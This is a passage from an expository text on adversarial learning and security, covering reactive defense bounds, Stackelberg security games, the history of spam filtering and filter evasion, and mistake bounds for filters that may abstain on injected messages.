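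Theorem 3 deals with this by comparing returns on attack as a ratio. The attacker's total payoff divided by its total cost is at most 1 + α times what it would have been against any fixed defense facing the same attacks, provided that

*T* ≥ (13/√2 · (1 + 1/α) · *W*)² · ln *E*,

where *W* is the sum of the surfaces of the edges that leave the start vertex. The condition on *T* stands in a footnote to the theorem.

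The ratio holds for every sequence of attacks, including one designed to exploit the algorithm. In the data center, the even split keeps the return on every attack at or below 1, so no sequence of attacks can have a return above 1 + α against the reactive defender in the long run.

With 100 edges, *W* = 1 and α = 0.1, the footnote requires about 47,000 rounds. That would take 129 years for a defender who updates once a day, and more than five years for one who updates every hour. This is also an easy case, because the proof requires every surface to be at least 1, so *W* = 1 means there is only one way in. With 100 entry edges of surface 1, the defender would need 10,000 times as many rounds, or about 470 million.

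These numbers of rounds are sufficient, but far fewer may be enough. When there is a single entry edge, the best fixed defense makes each attack cost the attacker 1, so the reactive defender is within 10% of that defense once the gap in Theorem 1 falls below 0.091. That happens after about 390 rounds, or 13 months of daily updates.

There is also a limit to how fast any reactive defender can learn. Barth and colleagues consider an attacker who picks at random between two parallel edges and pays at most 1/2 per round on average against every reactive strategy. One edge usually comes up more often, as with the coin-tossing attacker and the two filters, and a defender who had put the whole budget on that edge would have made the attacker pay more, by a total that grows as √*T*. A reactive defender therefore needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/α² to get within a fraction α of that defender,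 which matches the footnote except for the constant.

Applying the two theorems and the random attacker to three networks shows how far apart the figures are. All surfaces are 1, and the goal is to come within 10% of the best fixed defense:

| Network | Enough by the footnote to Theorem 3 | Enough by Theorem 1 | Fewer are not enough for any reactive defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 edges, both entries | 28,000 | 240 | 64 |
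| 100 edges, one entry | 47,000 | 390 | 11 |
| 100 edges, all entries | 470 million | 2.8 million | 62,000 |

The last column uses a somewhat harsh standard, because for the two networks with several entry points it compares the defender with a planner who knows in advance which edge chance will favor. Even so, a manager who reassigns staff every quarter would take 16 years to reach 64 rounds. With 100 entry points, a defense updated daily would take 170 years to reach 62,000. The guarantee is most useful for defenses that adjust automatically after every attack and for systems with few entry points.

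### When reacting beats planning

The planner in the theorems knows everything about the system. Real planners have to guess what attackers want, and a wrong guess can leave them worse off than waiting would have.

In one of Barth and colleagues' examples, eight edges of equal surface lead to eight vertices, only one of which has any reward. A planner who doesn't know which one can only divide the budget equally. This puts an eighth of the budget on the edge to the reward, so the attacker's return is eight times what it would be against an informed planner. The reactive defender leaves the first attack undefended, then moves its whole budget to the attacked edge and keeps it there as long as the attacker returns to that edge.

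Planners can also misjudge what motivates attackers. Suppose a company has headquarters worth 10 to an attacker and a satellite office worth 1, with one edge of surface 1 leading to each, and a defense budget of 9. If attackers care about profit, the best plan is to spend everything on headquarters, which leaves a profit of 1 at either site. If they care about return on their spending, this plan does very badly because the satellite office costs nothing to attack. The best plan is then to split the budget 10 to 1, which holds the return at both sites to about 1.2. The reactive algorithm is the same in both cases because it uses only the record of attacks.

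Reacting also takes advantage of attackers' mistakes. A software company that plans ahead and finds five equally serious vulnerabilities in its product would put equal effort into fixing each. A reactive company puts more effort into the one attackers are using. This saves money for as long as attackers don't notice the other four, but the first attack on each of those will still meet no defense.

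### Testing the two conditions

Barth and colleagues say their result requires that no single attack be catastrophic and that the budget be liquid, meaning the defender can move it without penalty.

The condition on catastrophes is easy to overlook because it does not appear in the formulas. Since payoffs cancel, the bounds stay the same even if one vertex is worth a million times more than the rest. The first attack on each edge meets no defense, regardless of what lies behind it. A company could therefore lose its most valuable asset in round 1 and still, in theory, converge to the best fixed defense.

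*Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2018) gives an example in which the possibility of one huge loss makes learning a bad idea. A guard can protect one of two targets at a time, and the attacker knows how often the guard is at each. The defender loses *L* if target 1 is successfully attacked and 1 if target 2 is. The same attacker returns every round, and it is equally likely to value target 1 twice as much as target 2 or to value both equally. If the guard spends two-thirds of its time at target 1, either type of attacker attacks target 2, assuming ties go the defender's way.

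To find out which attacker it faces, the defender has to guard target 1 less than that. An attacker who prefers target 1 then attacks it and succeeds at least a third of the time. The defender has a half chance of facing that attacker, so the expected loss from the test is about *L*/6. If the attacker values both targets equally, the defender can switch to an even split and lose 1/6 less per round, which reduces its expected loss by about *T*/12 over *T* rounds. Testing therefore helps only if *L* is less than about *T*/2. Over 1,000 rounds, the defender should play safe and not test if target 1 is worth more than about 500 times as much as target 2.

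Requiring a liquid budget is a milder assumption, partly because the algorithm moves money slowly. In the example with two edges and an alternating attacker, the learning defender moves a total of about 17 times its budget over 1,000 rounds. A defender who always moves the whole budget to the edge attacked last does so 999 times. If moving money wastes some of it, the learner wastes far less.

Some spending can't be moved. Barth and colleagues' example of a liquid resource is a security team that can switch from managing firewall rules to improving database access controls. Finished software for one of those jobs can't do the other. Because costs add up across the budget, the theorem still applies to the part that can move. A company that can reassign only a quarter of its spending will, in the long run, do about as well with that quarter as if it had chosen the best fixed allocation for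 it, but it can't change its original choices for the rest.

### Defenses that are all or nothing

The defender in this model doesn't need to randomize, because costs are linear. If the defender splits the budget evenly between two edges, the cost of every attack is the average of its costs when the whole budget is on one edge or the other. Tossing a coin to choose which edge gets the whole budget would give the same average cost, but only if the attacker couldn't see the result.

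A single patch doesn't work this way, because a half-finished patch usually stops nothing. Barth and colleagues acknowledge this and deliberately leave out the contest over individual patches. They argue that, for a manager looking at the whole company, the many small steps add up to something like a slope. If a defender has two holes and closing each takes 60% of the budget, splitting the budget evenly closes neither. The defender can close one, but the attacker will use the other. As in the game with two filters, only a random choice hidden from the attacker helps.

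Guards have the same problem, since a guard is either at a terminal or not. Researchers model this as a Stackelberg security game, in which the attacker knows the odds that each target is guarded but not where the guards will be today. The US Coast Guard, the Federal Air Marshals Service and the Los Angeles Airport Police use algorithms that compute the best odds. These algorithms require the attacker's aims as input. *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) showed how a defender can choose these odds when attackers with different aims arrive in an unknown order.

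In their model there are *n* targets and *k* types of attacker. The defender knows what each type values, but not which type will come next. Every round, a new attacker arrives and attacks whichever target is best for it, given the current odds that each target is defended. The benchmark is the best fixed odds against the same sequence of attackers, with each attacker responding to those odds. Regret measured this way is closer to policy regret than to ordinary regret, but the sequence of attackers doesn't depend on the defender's actions.

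The defender can choose among infinitely many odds, and a tiny change in them can make an attacker switch targets, so it can't simply run multiplicative weights over all of them. Balcan and colleagues divide the possible odds into regions within which every attacker type keeps attacking the same target. Within each region, the defender's average loss is linear in the odds, so the best choice is always at or very near a corner of a region.

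Blum and colleagues describe a small game in which one guard protects two equally valuable targets. Type 1 attackers want both targets equally, and type 2 attackers want only the first. If the guard is at the first target with probability *p*, both types attack that target when *p* is below 1/2, and type 1 switches to the second when *p* is above 1/2. The only corners are therefore 0, 1/2 and 1. The best choice is 1/2 if more than half the attackers are type 1, and guarding the first target almost all the time if fewer are, so the defender has to learn how common each type is.

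If the defender learns the attacker's type after each round, its regret grows at most in proportion to √(*Tn*²*k* log(*nk*)). If it only sees which target the attacker chose, the bound grows as *T*^(2/3) · *nk* · log^(1/3)(*nk*). This case is harder partly because some odds reveal nothing about the type. In the small game, the defender can't infer anything about it from an attack on the first target if *p* is below 1/2. The defender therefore divides the game into blocks and uses a few random rounds in each to play odds that separate the types, even if those odds are otherwise bad.

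Ignoring the constants that these bounds leave out, a defender with ten targets and five types would need about 200,000 rounds to bring its regret below 0.1 per round if it sees the types, and about 490 million if it sees only the targets. Later work improved both figures. *Learning in Auctions* (2015) uses a method that adds random noise to the record of past attackers and plays the best odds against the result. With five types that the defender sees, the method's regret bound falls to 0.1 per round after 2,000 rounds. The method also avoids tracking every corner, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of targets, but it needs a routine that finds the best odds against a known mix of attackers.

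In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) achieve regret that grows only as √*T* for a defender who sees only a single combined result for each round. The number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each can hit all change from round to round. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve slower growth in general. Their defender still knows in advance what each type of attacker wants.

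Balcan and colleagues' method also works with an algorithm that changes the odds only about once every √*T* rounds, or about every 30 rounds in a game of 1,000. This suits defenders who can't move their budgets quickly, and it gives attackers time to learn the new odds and respond to them as they do in the model. But the bounds assume myopic attackers. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* that an attacker who plans ahead may act against its immediate interest to mislead the defender. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) describes the assumption of a truthful attacker as overoptimistic.

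The length of the list of attacker types matters even more. Balcan and colleagues prove that if the list can be long enough, no algorithm has low regret, even if the defender learns each attacker's type after the round. In their proof, one guard covers three targets, and only attacks on the first and third harm the defender. The defender chooses *p*, the probability of guarding the first target, and guards the third the rest of the time. Each attacker attacks the harmless second target only if *p* falls within that attacker's interval. The first attacker's interval is either the lower or the upper half of the range from 0 to 1, and each later attacker's interval is one half of the interval before it. A coin flip decides which half, so the defender loses half the rounds on average whatever it does. Yet some value of *p* always lies inside all the intervals, and a defender who had used it from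 the start would have lost nothing. For a game of *T* rounds, the construction needs almost 2^(*T*+1) attacker types, so that the defender never meets the same type twice.

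## Spam filters and twenty years of retraining

The guarantees for learning defenders need many rounds, which email spam has provided. Spam made up about 10% of all mail in 1998 and as much as 80% by 2007, when a large service such as Microsoft's Hotmail might receive more than a billion spam messages a day. Researchers have collected spam since 1998, and the developers of SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, publish every version of their rules, so anyone can test a version of the filter on spam from before or after its release.

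### The loop on both sides

A filter that learns needs correctly labeled examples of spam and ordinary mail. Providers get these labels mainly from users who report spam and from decoy addresses (spam traps). Nobody uses a decoy address for real correspondence, so almost anything that arrives there is spam. The provider then retrains the filter on the new examples.

For its first learning filters, Microsoft had twenty users label their own mail by hand, trained a filter on it, and left the filter unchanged for many months. Words like "free" and "money" remained useful signs of spam throughout that time. Once filters spread and spammers began working around such words, Microsoft had to train on far more mail and update its filters frequently. By 2007 Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received, and its developers could train a new filter from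 scratch on over a million messages in about an hour.

Spammers opened accounts with the provider and sent test messages until one got through, and only then mailed in bulk. Some kept watching their test accounts during the mailing so they could change the message partway through. The provider had the advantage of pooling reports from hundreds of millions of users, while a spammer saw only a few accounts.

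Filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail only a few weeks old. Hotmail's developers also found that spammers adapted within a week of deployment to some techniques that had worked well on years of stored mail.

### Which tricks died out

In 2003, spammers had two popular ways to hide a word like "free" from a filter. They could write its letters as HTML character codes, which a mail program displays as normal letters, or split the word with an invisible HTML comment. Character codes appeared in 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail in 2003 and in essentially none by 2004, soon after filters began looking for them. Legitimate mail almost never encodes an ordinary letter, so one rule stopped every version of the trick. Spammers could split words in many ways, some of them hard to detect, and the share of spam with split words rose from 7% to 15% over the same period.

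Pu and Webb studied this kind of survival in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006). They used SpamAssassin, which checks each message against hundreds of rules, adds up the scores of the rules that match, and labels the message spam if the total passes a threshold, usually 5. Each rule detects one trick, so the share of a month's spam that matches a rule shows how popular that trick was then. Irwin and Friedman report the counts in *Spam Construction Trends*. Of 495 rules, 236 (48%) detected tricks that went extinct, meaning their share fell to zero or nearly zero. Another 64 (13%) detected tricks that kept a steady share, and 195 (39%) showed mixed or highly variable patterns.

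Irwin and Friedman repeated the study on 169,274 spam messages from South African mail servers and found that 51% of the tricks were extinct, 31% steady and 18% mixed. The extinction figure is less reliable than it looks, because they had to write their own definitions (Pu and Webb had not published theirs) and counted as extinct some tricks that were absent nearly all along. A trick also can't count as steady if it is missing in the final month, and with an average of 3,385 messages a month, a trick used in one message out of 5,000 has about an even chance of being missing in any given month.

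Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) also took the filter's own changes into account. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, they ran six SpamAssassin releases, dated 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million messages that spam traps had collected between 1998 and 2010. They switched off every rule that needed outside information, such as lists of bad addresses, so the test covered only the content and form of the messages. The first of these releases had 655 rules, and over the next five the developers added 1,088 and removed 1,268.

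For most tricks, the share of spam using them fell after SpamAssassin began to detect them, but some became more common. These are a few of the clearest cases, described in words rather than by the names of the rules:

| Trick or telltale sign | First release with the rule | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed Outlook message number | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
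| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Greeting typical of a home connection | 2004 | 1% | 7% |
| Greeting made up of four numbers | 2007 | 2% | 9% |

The greeting is what a computer sends when it connects to a mail server. Of the ten most persistent signs of spam that Guerra and colleagues list, five concern the greeting, while the signs that vanished are mostly things the spammer's mailing software writes into the message. The greetings were probably harder to change because they came from large numbers of infected home computers that spammers rented from other criminals, whereas a spammer could fix a bad date once, in one program.

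When a sign of spam persists, the rule that looks for it keeps working. jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) describes a public rule that was still effective. It looked for a particular format in the line that separates the parts of a message, and it matched about 17.5% of a collection of spam received between January 2004 and May 2005 and no legitimate mail. This rule was chosen to show that some very successful public rules last, so it is weak evidence of how long a typical rule lasts.

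It is harder to show that filters caused the extinctions. Guerra and colleagues found that the new rules in each release matched the most spam around the time the release came out and less afterward, except for the 2009 release, which was too recent to judge. They take this as evidence that spammers notice detection and change their methods. But developers write rules for tricks that are common at the time, and anything picked at its peak will tend to decline anyway. SpamAssassin also can't have started the extinction of HTML tricks for disguising words. Their slow decline began at the end of 2003, and SpamAssassin's first rules against them appeared in the June 2004 release. Other filters may have detected them earlier, as Hotmail did with encoded letters.

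### What a frozen filter would have caught

Guerra and colleagues also sorted the spam into four groups, according to which releases detected it:

| Group | Share of all the spam | Caught by the 2002 release | Caught by the 2007 release | Caught by the 2009 release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected by every release | 41% | 57% | 98% | 97% |
| Detected from 2007 on | 36% | 7% | 100% | 99% |
| Detected only by the 2009 release | 12% | 18% | 0% | 100% |
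| Hard for every release | 11% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

When each group is weighted by its size, the 2002 rules caught about 30% of all the spam, the 2007 rules 80% and the 2009 rules 87%. This is a rough measure of the value of updating, with two biases. The developers of the 2009 rules had already seen most of the spam, which favors their release. And if updates had stopped in 2002, spammers would have had less reason to change their messages, so the frozen filter would probably have caught more than 30% of the spam sent in response to it. The gain from updating would therefore be smaller if measured by policy regret. The collection also contains no legitimate mail, so the figures don't account for false positives.

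The bottom row of the table shows a drawback of removing rules. The 2007 release caught a third of the spam in that group, but the 2009 release, which dropped 253 rules and added only 92, caught almost none. The group had mostly disappeared before 2002, but it grew slightly in the last years of the data. Spam that the 2007 release detected best also became more common again in 2010, and Guerra and colleagues suggest that spammers may have returned to an old tactic because the newest release detected it poorly.

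Many spammers didn't change at all. About a fifth of the spam at the end of the period still belonged to the group that every release detected, with words like "Viagra" undisguised. The two-filter game has one attacker who answers every patch, but a real provider faces some senders who answer within days and others who still use old mailing software. A filter that learns only from the newest attacks can let the older ones back in, so Guerra and colleagues propose combining old and new filters. Multiplicative weights similarly never removes a filter from the pool.

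### Testing filters one message at a time

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations whose spam track tested filters under online learning from 2005 to 2007. Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2006) describes the procedure. A program gave the filter one message at a time, and the filter labeled it spam or legitimate and scored how likely it was to be spam. The program then revealed the right answer, and the filter could learn from it before the next message.

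Real users don't label every message immediately, so later tests gave filters slower or less complete feedback. Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* (2006) describes tests with delayed labels as well as immediate ones. In 2007, according to NIST's *Proceedings*, twelve groups each entered up to four filters for each of four kinds of feedback: immediate, delayed, partial and active. In the active test, the filter selected which messages to have labeled.

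The 2007 public data contained every message delivered to one mail server between April 8 and July 6, 2007, including 25,220 legitimate messages and 50,199 spam messages (Cormack and Lynam, 2007, *TREC 2007 Public Corpus*). In the delayed version, filters got labels for only the first 10,000 messages. If mail arrived at a steady rate, filters had labels for about 12 days and then none for 11 weeks, much like a trained filter that is deployed and left unpatched.

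The best filters used quite different methods. The 2005 winner was based on file compression. It built one model of spam and one of legitimate mail, compressed each new message with both, and chose the model that made the message smaller. Because it worked on the raw stream of data instead of on words, splitting a word or swapping letters did little to get spam past it. It was still strong in 2006, but according to Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2007), two other filters did about as well, and the differences among the three were too small to rank them with confidence. A team from Humboldt University did very well in the active test and several of the delayed ones with a filter trained extensively before the test began. Such training matters more when labels are scarce, because the filter has to rely on it for longer.

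Sculley and Wachman's *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track* (2007) describes their entry, a filter that learned from a sliding window of recent messages. They reported good results while varying the window's size to save computing time. Discarding old mail entirely is a cruder version of Barth and colleagues' advice to give older attacks less weight, and it risks the problem Guerra and colleagues found, where old tricks return once the filter no longer covers them.

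All of these tests replayed recorded mail. Spammers had written the spam in it to get past the filters running at the time, and they couldn't respond to the filters in the competition. TREC therefore measured how well a filter follows spam that changes for other reasons, which is the case ordinary regret describes, but it couldn't measure how quickly spammers would have beaten the winner. Hotmail lost the benefit of a new technique within a week, which suggests that how quickly spammers adapt matters at least as much.

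In these tests, old and new filters did about equally well on old and new mail, so spam had not clearly become harder to recognize. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, an undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute that was not peer reviewed, similarly found that SpamAssassin's effectiveness stayed about level over two years while both the filter and the spam changed. Both results could mean that spammers rotate among tricks, or that spammers and filters improve at the same rate.

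### Facebook and the length of each phase

In *Facebook Immune System*, Stein, Chen and Mangla describe a contest in which the defender's speed matters even more, because attackers can use the accounts gained in one successful attack on a social network to launch the next. The three worked at Facebook, and the figures are the company's own. In March 2011 the system made 25 billion checks a day, with peaks of 650,000 a second. A team of 30 people oversaw it, according to SBS, but it could act without their approval.

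The paper divides each round into four phases. In the attack phase, nobody has noticed the attack yet. In the detect phase, the defender has noticed it and is building a response. In the defense phase, the response works and the attacker hasn't found out why its messages fail. In the mutate phase, the attacker has found out and is looking for a way around the response. Attackers control the first two phases and the defender controls the last two, so Facebook tried to shorten the first two and lengthen the last two.

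In one phishing attack, messages led users to a fake page that collected their passwords, and the attackers used the stolen accounts to send more messages. Message volume started low, then grew exponentially within a couple of hours. The system detected the attack in hour 8 and began returning accounts to their owners, and the volume fell as the attackers lost the stolen accounts.

This is why Stein and colleagues often consider speed more important than accuracy. They prefer a classifier with 2% false positives today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, to one with 1% tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. If the rates apply to the affected users, the first classifier makes 20 mistakes and the second makes 1,000. The developers therefore built the system to load new rules and models without restarting. Previously, adding a feature required writing code and sending it to thousands of machines.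 Simple counts, such as how often users had posted a link in the past hour, updated within 15 milliseconds, while statistics that needed a whole day's data could be a day old.

Facebook hid its responses to lengthen the defense phase. Suspected phishers could still see their own phishing messages, but the intended victims couldn't, so the sending account no longer revealed whether a message had got through. Attackers could still find out with a second account on the receiving side, so hiding the response delays them but doesn't restore the secrecy that a randomized defense needs.

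To lengthen the mutate phase, developers chose features that were harder for attackers to change. Early phishing messages had predictable subject lines, and when filters caught those, the attackers added punctuation, HTML and images. Features based on IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on the internet, then forced the attackers to hire networks of infected machines. The IP features defeated this attack, but similar attacks continued.

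Facebook could also measure whether a rule worked by withholding the response from a small group of users and comparing them with everyone else. For instance, it could check whether people rejected the friend requests that a classifier had labeled unwanted. This comparison used live attacks, which TREC's recordings could not offer. Stein and colleagues don't report the results, so their account explains the design well but gives little evidence of how much spam the system prevented.

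### Addresses, identities and arrests

Retraining filters on the text of messages was one of several defenses, and some researchers thought it was the wrong one. Georgia Tech computer scientist Nick Feamster argued in a 2006 university announcement that content filters were losing because spammers could change their text more easily than anyone could build a filter. He proposed using network properties instead, which are harder to change.

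The simplest network defense is a shared list of addresses known to send spam. These lists raised spammers' costs, but most updated hourly, and some spammers bought enough capacity to send tens of millions of messages from one address before the list included it. Spammers exploited the same delay with web links. Samosseiko and Thomas (2006) describe a web domain that was registered at 1:28 one morning and appeared in spam traps at 1:30, too soon for any filter that waits for reports to block it.

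Spammers also rented infected home computers, in one case for as little as $3 a month each. Virus Bulletin's *An update on spamming botnets* (2009) examined about two million spam messages from January 2006 to May 2009 and found infected machines spreading widely across the IP address space. This makes blocking whole address ranges less useful than it had seemed when earlier studies found that most spam came from two ranges.

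Sender authentication lets a receiving server check that a message comes from the domain it claims to come from. It doesn't stop spam directly, because spammers can also register domains and authenticate them. When Microsoft's version, SenderID, first appeared, spammers used it more than legitimate senders did, but by 2007 almost 40% of legitimate mail complied. Authentication lets honest senders build a reputation that spammers can't use, so a provider can be stricter with unknown senders without blocking as much real mail.

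Prosecution removed individual spammers but had no visible effect on the total amount of spam. CAUCE's *This decade in spam 2006* reports that in 2006 the spammer Daniel Lin pleaded guilty, a court fined Sanford Wallace, and spam grew by 143%. It might have grown more without the cases. Wallace later surrendered to police again. iTnews' *Securing Facebook* reports that prosecutors accused him of using 500,000 compromised Facebook accounts to post about 27 million spam messages while a court order already barred him from the site.

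No study here separates these effects cleanly, but the test by Guerra and colleagues excluded address lists, so it gives some idea of how well content rules work alone. The best SpamAssassin release missed about 13% of the spam. If 80% of mail is spam, an inbox protected only by that release would get about one spam message for every two legitimate ones. This figure is somewhat too pessimistic, because SpamAssassin's threshold assumes that address lists contribute to the score. Even so, it is far enough above the level of spam users now expect that address lists and reputation must account for a good part of the difference.

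### What winning meant

Measured by volume, the defenders lost. Between 1998 and 2007, spam rose from about one message for every nine legitimate ones to four for every legitimate one, a factor of 36. By 2007, a filter had to stop more than 97% of spam to return inboxes to the unfiltered 1998 ratio.

Some of that growth was probably a response to the filters. If a filter stops 99 messages in 100, a spammer can reach the same number of readers by sending a hundred times as many, as long as sending stays cheap. A large volume of blocked spam can therefore be a sign that filters work. A falling volume is also ambiguous. In *Is Email Business Dying?*, Wang, Irani and Pu discuss a prediction that shrinking volume meant the end of the spam business, but they still call spam a persistent problem.

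The amount of spam that reaches users is a better measure, and by 2007 only a small fraction did. Google said in 2023 that Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If there were four spam messages for each real one, that rate would let through one spam message for every 250 real ones. The figure is Google's own, and a provider can count the spam it missed only if someone reports it or a later check finds it, so the true share stopped may be lower.

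This was a good result for the defender, but it depended on conditions that email happens to meet. A single spam message that gets through usually wastes a few seconds of its reader's time. A spammer needs millions of deliveries to make money, so a defense that works most of the time can ruin the business, and sending in bulk makes spam easy to notice. Filters look partly for repeated wording, and language models weaken that defense because they can reword a message for each recipient at little cost. They don't supply new sending addresses or a good reputation, which spammers already found expensive.

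## Whether attackers run out of new attacks

About half of the tricks that SpamAssassin's rules detected disappeared, but spammers kept finding new ones. A defender who learns from every loss wins outright only if new attacks run out or become steadily harder to find. Suppose an attacker has 100 hours, and the defender permanently blocks each attack after it succeeds. If every new attack takes an hour to find, the attacker succeeds 100 times. If the first takes one hour, the second two, the third three, and so on, the attacker succeeds 13 times. If the time starts at one hour and doubles with each new attack, the attacker succeeds only 6 times.

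### How many mistakes an attacker can force

When one of *N* filters is always right, the halving algorithm makes at most log₂ *N* mistakes. The Littlestone dimension gives an exact limit that also works for infinite pools of filters. It is defined using a mistake tree, in which each point holds a message and has two branches, one for spam and one for legitimate. The tree counts only if, for every path from top to bottom, some filter in the pool labels every message on that path correctly. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree.

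An attacker can send the message at the top of the tree, wait for the filter's answer, and follow the branch on which that answer is wrong. It can force *d* mistakes by repeating this down a tree of depth *d*, even though some filter in the pool would have been right every time.

A defender can also make at most *d* mistakes, a result that *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) credits to Littlestone. For each message, the defender splits the remaining filters into those that answer "spam" and those that answer "legitimate", and gives the answer of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. If that answer is wrong, the surviving group has dimension at most *d* − 1. If its dimension were still *d*, both groups would have trees of depth *d*, and putting the message on top of the two trees would give a tree of depth *d* + 1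 for the whole pool.

Suppose a program gives every message a spam score from 1 to 1,024, and messages are spam if they score at or above a certain cut-off. The attacker sends a message that scores 512. If the filter answers "spam", the right answer is "legitimate", and the cut-off lies between 513 and 1,024. If the filter answers "legitimate", the right answer is "spam", and the cut-off lies between 1 and 512. Either way, 512 possible cut-offs remain, and the attacker sends a message from the middle of those. After ten messages, one cut-off is left and the filter has made ten mistakes, the most that halving allows.

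Now let the score be any real number between 0 and 1. There is always another number in the middle:

| Message's score | Filter's answer | Right answer | Where the cut-off can still be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | spam | legitimate | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | legitimate | spam | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | spam | legitimate | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 0.6875 | spam | legitimate | 0.6875 to 0.75 |

The attacker can force a mistake in every round, however long the game lasts, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite even though the rule is very simple. A defender that randomizes can only halve its expected number of mistakes. Suppose the true cut-off is drawn at random in advance and the attacker knows it. The attacker can then keep sending the message in the middle of the range where the cut-off could still lie, and the defender has an even chance of being wrong each time.

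This infinity arises partly from treating the score as a real number. A computer that stores the score in 64 bits can represent at most 2⁶⁴ cut-offs, so halving makes at most 64 mistakes. But the limit grows with the number of adjustable values in the filter. A classifier with a million parameters of 16 bits each has up to 2 to the power 16 million settings, so the bound is 16 million mistakes, which is too high to be useful to a defender even if one of the settings is perfect.

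### Letting the filter abstain

All the messages that fool the cut-off filter score between the highest-scoring legitimate message seen so far and the lowest-scoring spam. A defender could decline to label messages in that gap, for instance by holding them for a person to check.

Goel and colleagues built a model around this option. In each round, the attacker either injects a message of its choice or lets an ordinary one arrive, drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The filter labels the message or abstains, then learns the right label but never whether the message was injected. Its loss counts every wrong label and every abstention on an ordinary message, but not abstentions on injected messages.

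A cut-off filter that abstains only in the gap never mislabels a message, and it rarely abstains on ordinary ones. Among *n* ordinary messages in random order, only the nearest one on each side of the cut-off can fall into the gap left by the others, so the latest message does so with probability at most 2/*n*. Over 1,000 ordinary messages, this adds up to at most about 14 abstentions on average. Injected messages can only narrow the gap, so sending more of them doesn't raise this limit.

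Abstaining whenever there is any doubt fails for slightly richer pools. Suppose spam can occupy two separate bands of scores, and ordinary messages almost never fall in the second band. Almost any score could then belong to the second band, so a filter following this rule abstains on nearly everything. Goel and colleagues suggest a different rule. If the nearest known scores on both sides of a message have the same label, the filter uses that label, and otherwise it abstains. Each mistake then reveals a band, or a gap between bands, that contained no known scores. The number of bands therefore limits the number of mistakes, as a finite number of attack families would.

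For general pools, the limit depends on the VC dimension, which is much smaller than the Littlestone dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of messages for which the pool's filters can produce every combination of labels. For cut-offs it is 1, because no cut-off can label one message spam and a higher-scoring one legitimate.

If the filter knows the distribution of ordinary messages, Goel and colleagues' method makes at most *d*² log *T* mistakes over *T* rounds for a pool of VC dimension *d*, and at most 6*d* wrong abstentions on average. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved both figures with a method that tracks a single number:

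Θ = 1 + *βρ*₁ + *β*²*ρ*₂ + … + *β*ᵈ*ρ*_*d*.

Here *ρ*ₖ is the probability that the remaining filters shatter *k* ordinary messages drawn at random, and the defender chooses *β*. For each message, the filter works out what Θ would become under each possible label. It abstains if both values stay large, and otherwise gives the label with the larger value. Each mistake cuts Θ to at most three-quarters of what it was. Since Θ starts at no more than (1 + *β*)ᵈ and never falls below 1, the filter makes at most *d* log(1 + *β*)/log(4/3) mistakes. This is the halving argument again, with Θ in place of the number of filters.

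An ordinary message rarely leaves both values large. That would require the remaining filters to shatter the message together with others, and Θ already gives heavy weight to that possibility. The chance is at most 2/*β* per round, so with *β* = *T* the filter wrongly abstains at most twice on average over the game. For *d* = 10 and a million rounds, Goel and colleagues' bounds allow roughly 1,400 mistakes and 60 wrong abstentions, while Blanchard and colleagues' bounds allow 480 and 2.

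The problem is much harder if the filter doesn't know what ordinary messages look like, since its only record of them also contains the attacker's injections. Edelman and Goel, in *Optimal Lower Bounds and New Upper Bounds for Sequential Prediction with Abstention*, showed that total error must then grow at least as fast as √*T* for some pools with a VC dimension of only 1. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, proved that for any α between 0 and 1, some attacker can force such a filter to make either *T*^α/32 mistakes or *T*^(1−α)/2 wrong abstentions on average. With α = 1/3 and a million rounds, a filter that averages fewer than three mistakes against that attacker must hold back an average of at least 5,000 ordinary messages.

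Yu and Blanchard also gave the first method that works for every pool with a finite VC dimension. Blanchard and colleagues then gave a method that makes on the order of *T*^α mistakes and *dT*^(1−α) wrong abstentions, which no other method can beat by more than a constant factor. This guarantee holds for attackers who fix all their injections in advance. Similar guarantees exist for attackers who react to the filter when the pool has extra structure, such as a pool of linear classifiers, but Yu and Blanchard leave the general case open.

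The models leave out a lot that matters to deployed filters. They assume that some filter in the pool is always right, which excludes any attack that gets past the whole pool. They also assume that ordinary messages always come from the same distribution, but a news event or a new group of users can quickly change what people send. Finally, they require the filter to learn of every mistake, which it can't do when nobody notices a jailbreak. Goel and colleagues' method for a known distribution does still work without the right label after an abstention.

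Abstaining on an attack does no harm when a chatbot refuses the attacker. But if each abstention takes a reviewer's time, an attacker can exhaust the reviewers by sending borderline messages. Computation is another obstacle. Goel and colleagues study only how many rounds learning takes, and no practical filter could come close to estimating how many messages the remaining settings of a large neural network can shatter.

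### Whether software runs out of flaws

Operating systems offer a more direct test. A released version contains a fixed set of flaws, and if each fix removes one without adding another, people should find fewer flaws as the version ages.

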